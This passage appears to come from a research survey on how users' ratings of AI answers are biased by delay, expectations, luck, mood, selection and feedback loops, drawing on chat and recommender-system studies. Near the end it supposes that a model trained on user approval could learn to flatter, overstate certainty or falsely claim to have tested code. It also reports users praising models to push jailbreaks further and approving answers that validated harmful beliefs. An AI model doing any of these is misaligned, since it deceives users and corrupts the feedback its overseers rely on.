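The researchers conclude that delays above 4 seconds harm the experience. This threshold is approximate because they tested no delays between 4.0 and 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign of thinking, most ratings differed significantly only between the shortest and longest delays. Some characters filled the silence with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the delay seem shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

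Waits of nine seconds were associated with better ratings in a text chat, but waits of 6.5 seconds were associated with worse ratings in conversation. Different norms about response time probably explain much of the difference. Maslych and colleagues cite research showing that people usually answer each other in under a second, and that a silence of more than four seconds can signal a breakdown in communication.

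### Opposite reactions to the same delay

Users of the same product can also react in opposite ways. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022), 202 people recruited from a student pool used a chatbot that recommended mobile phone plans. It replied either almost instantly or after 2.3 seconds on average, with the same programmed dialogues in both versions. Participants then rated the chatbot's social presence, meaning how much the exchange felt like human contact.

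Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, had 160 people in Taiwan chat with a companion chatbot for five days. It replied either at once or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. (The paper's abstract puts the instant replies at about 3 seconds and its methods section at 0.1.)

The table shows average ratings from these two studies and from one of Efendić and colleagues' experiments, all on scales of 1 to 7.

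| Rating | Group or source | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence (Gnewuch and colleagues) | New to chatbots | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| | Had used chatbots before | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Satisfaction (Wang and Lo) | Aged 18–23 | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| | Aged 56–81 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| Accuracy of a prediction (Efendić and colleagues) | From a colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| | From an algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

An overall average can hide such differences. Across all of Gnewuch and colleagues' participants, average social presence was 3.71 with instant replies and 3.76 with delayed ones. But the researchers estimate that the delay raised social presence by 0.69 points for new users and lowered it by 0.51 for experienced ones, after adjusting for age, gender and sociability. They attribute this to new users expecting a chatbot to reply at a human pace and experienced users expecting it to reply instantly.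 The researchers could not assign experience at random, so some other difference between the groups may be responsible.

Wang and Lo's test shows that the delay affected older and younger adults differently, but it does not establish their conclusion that older adults preferred the delay. They did not test the older group separately, and its gain of 0.31 points is only about 1.1 times the standard error implied by the paper's figures. The younger group's loss of 0.82 points is almost three times its standard error. Older participants' intention to keep using the chatbot also did not rise with the delay.

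These results are evidence against any fixed correction for latency, such as adding or subtracting a set number of points for each second of waiting, because even the direction of the effect depends on the medium, the task and the user. Suppose that ratings of answers followed the same pattern as Gnewuch and colleagues' estimates, and a company subtracted 0.69 points from every rating given after a delay. This would correct new users' ratings, but experienced users' ratings, which the delay had already lowered by 0.51 points, would end up 1.20 points too low.

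If server load alone determines the wait, even a badly wrong correction for waiting time at worst adds noise. But if long answers cause long waits, a wrong correction may teach the model to write answers of the wrong length. In that case, a company would need to use data from its own product to estimate how waiting affects feedback for different users and tasks, and update those estimates as users' expectations changed.

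### Expectations and labels

Researchers often study expectations with a placebo, an AI system that does nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. Some participants believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them, but nobody received any help and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. Believing they had AI support raised participants' expectations of their own performance, and these expectations remained higher after they had finished the puzzles.

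People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may be only because good puzzle-solvers expect to do well. If expectations do improve performance, they could raise a rating both by making people judge more generously and by helping them get a better result.

*AI enhances our performance* (2023) also gave people a sham AI, and the placebo effect persisted even when the researchers described the system negatively. After using it, participants still believed it had been effective, and a statistical model of their decisions indicated that they had also gathered information faster. A disclaimer may therefore do little to lower users' expectations.

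Both studies measured beliefs about performance rather than ratings of particular answers. *AI enhances our performance* cites an earlier study in which fake controls for a social media feed increased users' satisfaction, a measure closer to a product rating. In a still closer case, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people the same conversational AI in 2023 but told them different things about its motives. People who believed its motives were caring judged it to be more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its task.

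Telling people who produced an answer can also change how they rate it. In another of Efendić and colleagues' studies, 302 people judged sales forecasts that were actually random numbers. They rated the forecasts as more accurate when they believed an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had made them. The difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. This preference may not extend to poems or personal advice, since people consider forecasting easy for an algorithm.

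If users know that they are talking to a new or more expensive model, they may expect more of it, and their ratings will then partly reflect the model's name. A company can avoid this by hiding the name during comparisons. Knowing only that an answer comes from an AI cannot make users prefer it to another, because every answer in an AI product comes from an AI.

### Outcomes that depend on luck

Ben's thumbs-down after the crash could be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when luck determined the result. Baron and Hershey showed this in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the same choice, made with the same information, more highly when it ended well.

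The equivalent experiment for AI would give everyone the same advice, randomize whether it worked, and then ask for a rating. There is little direct evidence of this kind. The closest study is *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), in which people worked on a task with an artificial agent and then rated its traits, including its benevolence. Other things being equal, participants who did better in the task tended to rate the agent as more benevolent. The researchers regard this as irrelevant information influencing the rating.

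But success was not assigned at random, so more trusting people may have both worked better with the agent and rated it more kindly. The study therefore shows that ratings of an agent can follow the user's own success, but it does not show how much of a rating is due to luck.

Outcome bias is also hard to distinguish from sensible learning. A user who cannot read code has little evidence of its quality apart from whether it runs, so a lower rating after a crash may be reasonable. To isolate the bias, an experimenter would have to make clear to participants that chance decided the outcome, then check whether their ratings still followed it. Without such experiments, a company has no good estimate of how many thumbs-downs to attribute to bad luck.

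### Mood

People may also have a feeling caused by something else and mistake it for a reaction to the answer. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* offers this as a hypothesis to explain its results. Participants who had done well may have felt good and treated that feeling as information about the agent.

The idea that people treat their mood as evidence about what they are judging became well known through experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983. People interviewed on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days, but the difference faded when the interviewer mentioned the weather before asking about satisfaction. Apparently, once people had another explanation for their mood, they stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. But in 2017, Yap and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the effect of mood on such judgments.

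There is even less direct evidence that mood changes ratings of AI answers. A good test would randomly put people in a better or worse mood and then have them rate identical answers. Tan and colleagues' data offer only an indirect check. Their participants reported little frustration, with averages between 10 and 17 on a scale of 100, and the delays did not change it significantly. Frustration therefore probably does not explain the differences they found between short and long waits. Their experiment did not test how an already furious user rates an answer.

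### When users decide whether to rate

In these experiments, researchers asked every participant for a rating, so the results cannot show whether a delay makes unhappy users of a real product more likely to give a rating or more likely to leave without giving one. Unlike ordinary users, participants with assigned tasks also have those tasks as a reason to continue.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found a case of random assignment in the ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government website that shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and invites them to vote. From March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same prompt, the site decided at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it and took a median of 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a replay.

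Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points among votes that picked a winner. Voters also called replayed answers superficial or incorrect more often. In a second comparison, which the site had not randomised, the same stored texts won 57% of votes that picked a winner when they appeared gradually and 29% when replayed. Replayed answers also received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down.

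The effect looks much larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but the measures differ. Picking a winner turns even a slight preference into a full vote, whereas a rating scale can record it as a fraction of a point. The prompts were also unusual. Many were short questions that visitors often repeat, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the analysis.

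On the same site, answers of the same length took longer when a model provider's servers were busy, which had little to do with the visitor. These slower answers did not win detectably more or fewer votes, but each doubling of the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which 23% did on average. Most of this drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. Tan and colleagues found no such change, perhaps because their participants had tasks to finish.

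When congestion made answers slower, visitors were also more likely to react to at least one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that visitors used the wait to rate the answer that had already arrived. The faster answer could then get extra thumbs-up because the other was late.

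## Field studies of clicks, reviews and recommender systems

Search engines, music services and video apps were learning from their users' reactions long before chat assistants existed. Their logs also reflected more than people's opinion of an item. They were affected by the item's position on the screen, who chose to respond and what else was happening at the time. Over two decades, researchers have separated some of these influences, either by assigning one of them at random or by finding one that the rated item could not have caused.

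### Clicks and position on the page

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested whether a click on a search result can be read as a vote for it. They asked students to answer ten questions with Google while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. In the first phase, participants looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more often. This could simply mean that Google's first result was usually better.

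In the second phase, with 22 new participants, the researchers secretly varied the order of Google's results. Some participants saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by relevance. The table shows the number of searches in which a participant clicked only one of the top two results.

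| Order shown | More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Participants clicked the first result more often than the second even when the second was better, by 15 to 9. The researchers attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. Relevance also mattered, since the margin was 34 to 2 when the first result was better. The numbers are small, but the bias toward the first result appears in both cases.

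Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. When the results were shown in reverse order, participants looked further down the page, clicked less often (0.64 times per search instead of 0.80) and chose less relevant links. A click therefore means roughly that the link seemed the best of those the user noticed, which may not be very good.

The researchers then looked for a way to interpret clicks that would be reliable despite these biases. They inferred only that someone who clicked the third result after skipping the second preferred the third to the second. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The accuracy did not change significantly when the order of the results was swapped or reversed.

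Another rule, that people prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, was even more accurate in the first phase, at 84%. That figure is misleading because the rule mostly confirms Google's existing order, which is often right. Even a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would have produced preferences that were 62% accurate. Feedback can therefore agree well with expert judgment and still contain little information about how to improve the system.

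### Ratings that people choose to give

Clicks are plentiful, but most users of a music service never rate most songs. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured how these missing ratings affect the data. In 2006, they studied 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio, who could rate the song that was playing from one to five stars. They compared the ratings these listeners had given in normal use with the listeners' ratings of ten songs picked at random for each person.

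Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The difference came from which songs people had rated, not from harsher judgment in the study. When the same person rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings agreed well.

Using 400 of the listeners, the researchers estimated the chance that a song's rating would appear in the normal log, depending on what that rating would be:

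| Listener's opinion | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating in the log | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

In a survey of listeners, 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", 78% said the same about songs they hated, and only 37% said so about songs they felt neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the low figure for neutral songs to the design of the service. Listeners could control what the station played only by rating songs, so rating was worth the effort only for songs they wanted to hear more or less often.

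The log probably contained so few one-star ratings because the station used earlier ratings to avoid songs its listeners would hate, leaving them few chances to rate one. The missing ratings, and therefore the percentages in the table, reflect both what the system played and what listeners chose to rate.

Selection this strong can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of listeners would give one song five stars and 90% would give it one star, while everyone would give a second song three. The true averages are 1.4 and 3.0. If the chances in the table applied to both songs, about 64% of the first song's logged ratings would be five stars, and its logged average would be 3.6, higher than the second song's. With star ratings, unlike thumbs, this reversal can happen even when selection depends only on how satisfied people are.

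The researchers also trained models to predict the ratings of the random songs. A model that ignored the selection was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. Giving the model the estimated chances reduced its error to 0.71, but those estimates came from the 400 listeners' ratings of random songs. The improvement was much smaller when the model learned the chances itself, starting from those estimates.

An ordinary test would have missed the problem because it would have used more of the same self-selected ratings. Marlin and colleagues describe the extreme case of a log that contains only five-star ratings. A model that always predicts five stars makes no errors on such a log, even if users would give every unrated item one star. YouTube's ratings were close to this extreme, with about 90% at five stars.

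### Other people's votes

On many websites, people see earlier ratings before they give their own. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect on a social news site where users voted comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote, up or down, and left others alone.

A positive first vote made later users 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. A negative first vote had no such lasting effect because users tended to correct it.

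Collecting more votes reduces the effect of one lucky vote only if the voters judge independently. Here, the lucky vote influenced later voters, so the comment's score stayed too high.

### Weather and weekends

Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, studied how circumstances affect reviews by looking at rain at former guests' homes, which hotels cannot influence. They combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records for guests' homes and for the hotels. On rainy days, people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and these averaged 0.1 points lower, a drop equal to 59% of the gap in average rating between four-star and five-star hotels.

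Brandes and Dover suggest that rain both worsens people's mood and gives them more time to write. This fits the text of almost 300,000 reviews, in which rainy-day reviews were less happy but longer and more detailed. However, *How rainy-day blues affect customers’ evaluation behavior* matched reviews on a booking platform to hourly weather and found that people put less into their written reviews while it was raining. It also found lower ratings in rain, so the evidence that rain lowers ratings is stronger than the evidence for the extra-time explanation.

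If a hotel chain trained a system on its reviews, most of the weather's effect would be noise, because good and bad hotels both get reviews on rainy days. It would become bias if some hotels drew more of their guests from rainy places. If half of one hotel's reviews came on rainy days and only a tenth of another's did, the first would lose about 0.04 points from the weather alone.

Correcting such ratings for mood could go wrong, as the effect of weekends shows. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings across 400 million reviews on 33 platforms were lower at weekends, even though people are usually happier then. The share of five-star ratings was 3% lower at weekends in relative terms, and the share of one- to three-star ratings was 6% higher. Weekend ratings were lower on 26 of the 33 platforms. Review-platform staff surveyed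 for the paper had expected weekend reviews to be more positive.

Ratings were lower at weekends mainly because different people wrote reviews then. People who reviewed at weekends gave lower ratings on average than people who reviewed only on weekdays. The same person's ratings also changed somewhat between weekdays and weekends, but this mattered less on most platforms. In two tests, the researchers randomly chose when to ask people for a review, and requests sent at weekends brought in more negative reviews.

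An AI company could make a similar mistake if it released a new model on a Friday and compared its weekend ratings with the old model's ratings from earlier in the week. Professionals may use a coding tool mostly on weekdays and hobbyists mostly at weekends, so the comparison would partly be between two groups of users. An A/B test would avoid this problem.

### Watch time and video length

Video apps rely heavily on watch time because nearly every view produces it. But watch time also depends on the video's length. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after 90 seconds has watched for longer than someone who finishes a 40-second video. A system that maximises raw watch time will therefore favour long videos, including ones that people abandon.

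The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with 400 million daily users, adjusts for this. OneRec is the model that generates its recommendations. The company first groups the videos in a user's history by length, with each group covering a wider range of lengths than the one before. It then compares the time spent on a new video with the same user's times for others in that group:

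q = (number of past videos in the group watched for no longer than this one) / (number of past videos in the group)

Suppose a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 18 of 20 earlier videos of similar length for no longer than that. Then q is 0.9. If the same user watches 90 seconds of a ten-minute video, and watched only 6 of 20 earlier videos of similar length for no longer than that, q is 0.3. The first video gets the higher adjusted score even though its raw watch time is lower.

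For training, Kuaishou gives a reward of +1 to views in the top quarter of adjusted scores, −1 to any video the user explicitly dislikes, and 0 to everything else. A video that the user skips after one second therefore gets the same reward as one the user found fairly good. The adjustment compares each user only with themselves, so it removes differences between patient and impatient viewers. It does not distinguish between someone who kept watching out of enjoyment and someone who kept watching because the video led them to expect something that never came.

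Kuaishou compared this direct signal with a reward model in live A/B tests. The reward model combined predictions of several kinds of behaviour, while the direct signal relied mainly on watch time. A third version used both. The table shows the results on the main app, as changes from the previous version of OneRec. (All three versions also had a new architecture, so the differences between columns are more informative than the gains themselves.)

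| Measure | Reward model | Direct signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

The direct signal was very slightly ahead on time in the app, which the company treats as its most important measure, and far behind on likes, comments and forwards. The pattern was the same in the company's lighter app, Kuaishou Lite. Each method mostly improved what its reward measured. The choice of measure also mattered in a small Google experiment. *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, by Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone, found no clear pattern in users' ratings of a fast and a slow search engine after each block of searches, but users chose the fast one more often when the slow one took four or five seconds.

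The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* also argues that direct signals are harder to hack, because a video earns a reward only if a real person watches it, so there are no prediction errors to exploit. Direct signals also require less computation, because the company does not have to generate and score extra recommendations. With the reward model, it had the resources to do this for only 1% of users.

The argument is right about errors in the reward model, but the live tests did not measure reward hacking. They also changed two things at once: whether the reward used real or predicted reactions, and which reactions it counted. Watch time is only a stand-in for satisfaction, so a recommender that fills the feed with videos people can't stop watching but later regret would score well on real behaviour.

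Another Kuaishou test shows the value of feedback on a system's own choices. When the company trained OneRec on reactions to recommendations from its older system, time in the app rose by 0.17% but comments fell by 5.0%. When it added reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, keeping the amount of data about the same, time in the app rose by 0.23% and comments by 6.4%. Old logs contain little data on choices that the old system rarely made. But training a system on reactions to its own choices also creates a feedback loop, in which those choices affect what it learns next.

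### Systems that learn from their own recommendations

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half of the recommended songs in either genre. The loop then works as follows:

1. By chance, the service starts by recommending 60% jazz and 40% folk.
2. The listener plays half of each, so 60% of the plays in the log are jazz.
3. The service treats the number of plays as a measure of taste and favours the apparent winner. Say it sets each genre's share in proportion to the square of its plays. Jazz then gets 69% of the recommendations.
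4. The listener again plays half of everything, and the next round of training raises jazz to 84%. The round after that raises it to 96%.

The listener's taste never changed. The service could have avoided the mistake by dividing plays by recommendations, which would have given 50% for both genres. But if it stops recommending folk altogether, it can't calculate this rate for folk, and it can no longer tell from the log that the listener likes it.

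Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such loops with 100 artificial users whose true preferences were fixed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user picked one item according to

choice = the item with the highest n^(−0.8) · P

where n is the item's position in the recommendations and P is the part of its value that the user can foresee. Position matters a great deal under this rule. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as valuable. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true preferences. In one version they trained each recommender once, and in another they retrained it at every step on all the data so far.

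Users' choices became more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened this effect without making users better off. According to *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool that recreates the experiment, users became more alike than they would have if everyone had received the recommendations that suited them best, so shared tastes do not fully explain the similarity. The users whose behaviour had become most like other people's benefited least.

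The result depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. Simulated users could already foresee about 98% of an item's value on average, which left a recommender little to add. Real users know much less about a film they have never heard of, so a recommender has more chance to help them.

Chaney and colleagues also point out that testing a new recommender on logs from an old one favours recommenders that resemble the old one, because users could mostly choose only what the old one had shown them.

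Newer simulations show that feedback loops matter, but their results differ on some of the effects. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop whose recommender is periodically retrained on purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while total demand became concentrated on fewer of them. Customers became more alike with some recommenders but not with others. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that when users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, individual variety shrank over time with every recommender and dataset tested. Concentration on popular items is therefore a safer prediction than a narrowing of each person's choices.

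Experiments on real platforms are rarer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of a short-video app. For a randomly chosen group of users, the app gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did not change other users' feeds.

Late-night use in the chosen group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Those users rarely saw such videos, so their ordinary behaviour did not lead the system to recommend more of them. The campaign made the system show these users celebrity videos. They responded, and it kept recommending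 related videos afterwards.

According to this explanation, the recommender learned that people liked the celebrities, but its data did not include the message to stop watching. Random assignment establishes that the campaign raised use. The explanation is less certain because a change in users' habits could also have lasted for weeks, but the researchers support it with logs showing that the mix of recommended videos also changed.

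The campaign also shows that breaking a loop can give a system more accurate information about its users without serving them better. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between content and tastes, but the app's operator ran the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy.

### What carries over to chat assistants

Presentation probably also affects which answer users choose when an AI model offers several. If a coding tool lists several suggestions, programmers may accept the first more often because of its position. The remedy that worked for clicks, comparing options that the same person saw at the same moment, applies here too, but not to an ordinary chat, which shows one answer at a time.

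Selection is likely to be at least as serious in chat ratings. Most LaunchCast listeners' opinions went unrecorded, although rating a song changed what they heard next. A thumbs-up in a chat usually brings the user no visible benefit. The reasons for rating also differ, so a company cannot apply LaunchCast's percentages to chat and would need some ratings from randomly chosen conversations to estimate its own.

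Social influence matters less for chat assistants because people in a private chat do not see how others rated the answer. But chat assistants do have feedback loops. If a model learns to stop asking clarifying questions because they get few thumbs-up, the next log will contain hardly any of them, and the company will have little evidence that they were useful.

The largest difference between recommender systems and AI assistants is that a catalogue item stays the same while many people rate it. Every song in the LaunchCast study already had at least 500 ratings, so one listener's bad mood could barely change its average. An assistant usually gives a particular answer only once, so the company has to pool the ratings of answers that seem similar. A habit such as opening with an apology can then get credit or blame for ratings that had another cause.

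A recommender also can't rewrite a video to raise its score, whereas a language model can change any feature of its answers that affects the score. People who make videos adapt to what the app promotes, but slowly, and the recommender can still choose only from what they have made. Kuaishou adjusts for length by comparing each video with others of similar length, which is reasonable because a video's length is set before anyone watches it. If a company judged answers in the same way, the model could learn to write at whatever length had the weakest competition.

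This also limits the argument that direct user signals are harder to hack. Training on them would stop a chat model from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but it could still exploit users' mistakes. It could learn to add a compliment, sound more certain than it should or say that it had tested code when it hadn't. A user who believed the model might click thumbs-up, and the log would record this as real approval.

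## Conversation logs on who gives feedback and why

Some users explain their reaction in their next message. A thumbs-down on a chart shows only that the user disliked something, but a message asking for a label on the y-axis also shows what to change. Researchers have searched large collections of real conversations for comments like this. They didn't randomize anything, so their studies can describe when people react and what they write, but can't show how much of a reaction was due to the answer.

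### When users comment on an answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and its users mostly brought everyday tasks. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models. The researchers labelled the user messages in 109 conversations. They counted a message as positive feedback if it praised the previous answer, and as negative feedback if it repeated or rephrased the request, pointed out an error, or asked for something the answer had left out.

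By this definition, feedback was very common and mostly negative. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. The overall share is uncertain because the paper's scores for automatic detection on the same conversations imply about 67% in one test and 25% in another.

The high counts don't mean most answers were bad. A request to label the y-axis counts as negative feedback even if the user thought of the label only after seeing the chart. And many satisfied users had already left by the fifth message.

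Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of feedback other than a poor answer. Refusals explained little, since the models refused fewer than 3% of requests and did so about as often before praise as before complaints. The type of request mattered more. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from conversations where users were trying to make a model break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded all praised answers would train its model to give in to such attempts.

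In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for quality than randomly chosen ones (0.33 vs. 0.31), mainly because they called for more creativity (0.55 vs. 0.24). They scored lower for specificity and technical accuracy. People may be more likely to praise a story than a spreadsheet formula.

Labelling by hand is too slow for a large log, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback. On the conversations they had labelled themselves, it missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Training data collected this way therefore include the detector's mistakes as well as the ambiguity in users' feedback.

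### Using the comments to improve answers

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, write replacements for answers that had drawn complaints. In one version of the test it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to answer the original requests with the replacements.

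GPT-4 graded the trained models on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and WildBench, a set of real requests that are more than five times as long on average.

| Model and source of complaints | MTBench, complaint unseen | MTBench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
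| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MTBench score in three of the four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all of them. The researchers suggest that targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. They also suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

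The second explanation fits how the training worked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the trained model would see only the first request, so it would learn to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe.

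Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such cases before testing whether feedback helps. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each piece of negative feedback by whether acting on it would improve the answer for other people with the same question. This filter kept feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and crucial omissions, and rejected feedback that reflected personal taste or one user's circumstances. Only 47.9% of the negative feedback passed. A human reviewer checked 165 of the classifications, found 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

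The rejected feedback may still help adapt answers to the person who gave it. Some of it may also apply to other users. If most people who asked a certain question wanted a shorter answer, the company would have good reason to shorten it, but a filter that examines one complaint at a time would reject all of these requests as matters of taste.

The researchers then had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise 1,000 answers from the remaining real conversations, once with the feedback and once without. They also created 2,000 flawed answers by inserting known errors, such as a swapped cause and effect, into good answers, and wrote simulated complaints that explained how to fix them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the issue. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

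| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only correct revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, small | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Inserted errors, large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted errors, small | 49% | 81% | 81% |

The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the issue and the other revision did not. The real conversations included 215 such cases for the large model and 274 for the small one. A reliable judge would have preferred the successful revision almost every time.

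Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that feedback is useful but that AI judges often miss the benefit, because they and the models they judge lack the same information. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the inserted error unaided, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also included more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

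Liu and colleagues' own comparisons are consistent with this. When their reward model saw only the original LMSYS request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of comparisons. When it also saw the complaint, the share rose to 48%.

The results for real conversations are much less certain than those for inserted errors, because the AI judge often disagreed with human labels about what counted as fixed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the AI judge and the human labels was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 cases compared from real conversations. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to 62% raw agreement if both raters accept half of the revisions, and to 85% if both accept 89% of them.

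Mistakes in these decisions also affect the 34% and 54% figures, since misjudging either revision can wrongly put a case in the comparison. If the revision made without feedback was actually better in a third of the 215 cases, even a perfect judge would appear to be right only 67% of the time. The test of a fix also favoured revisions made with feedback, because a revision passed if it did what the feedback requested. Real users' requests could be mistaken.

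The experiments with inserted errors are therefore better evidence that feedback helps and that a strong judge can overlook the improvement. But the simulated complaints were always accurate, so they aren't evidence of how often real ones are. The experiments also involved no training, so they don't establish why Liu and colleagues' models did worse on WildBench. GPT-4 graded both WildBench and MTBench, and using the complaint usually helped on MTBench. A biased judge could explain both results only if the bias was stronger on harder questions. That is plausible, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test it.

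### Repairing an answer and rewarding it

Feedback can help a model repair an answer by showing what to change for this user. That does not make it a valid reward for the answer, which has to reflect how the answer compares with others the model could have given in the same situation.

Suppose Ben writes that the program still doesn't work because the database password has expired. The assistant can respond by explaining how to renew the password. But a training system that treated the message as a complaint about the sorting function would penalise correct code. Similarly, the vegan request is a good reason to change the recipe for that user, but a poor reason to lower its score for everyone.

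Liu and colleagues also used feedback as a reward, training models with KTO, a method that makes answers with positive labels more likely and answers with negative labels less likely. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral's score barely changed with LMSYS feedback but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat feedback. Because the detector made so many errors, these mixed results don't show how well accurate labels would have worked.

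Even a complaint without an explanation can help a model fix its answer. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with inserted errors, telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. But every answer in those tests contained an error. If Ben wrote only "wrong" after the crash, the assistant might look for a bug in code that had none.

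### Approval of conversations that could harm the user

A user may also sincerely approve of an answer that harms them. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported how users had rated potentially harmful conversations with Claude. They used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Typical examples were Claude confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted, declaring someone's partner toxic, or writing messages for the user to send word for word to a romantic interest.

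Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms, and this held across topics. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted value judgments or taken actions that were not in line with their values, but it was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

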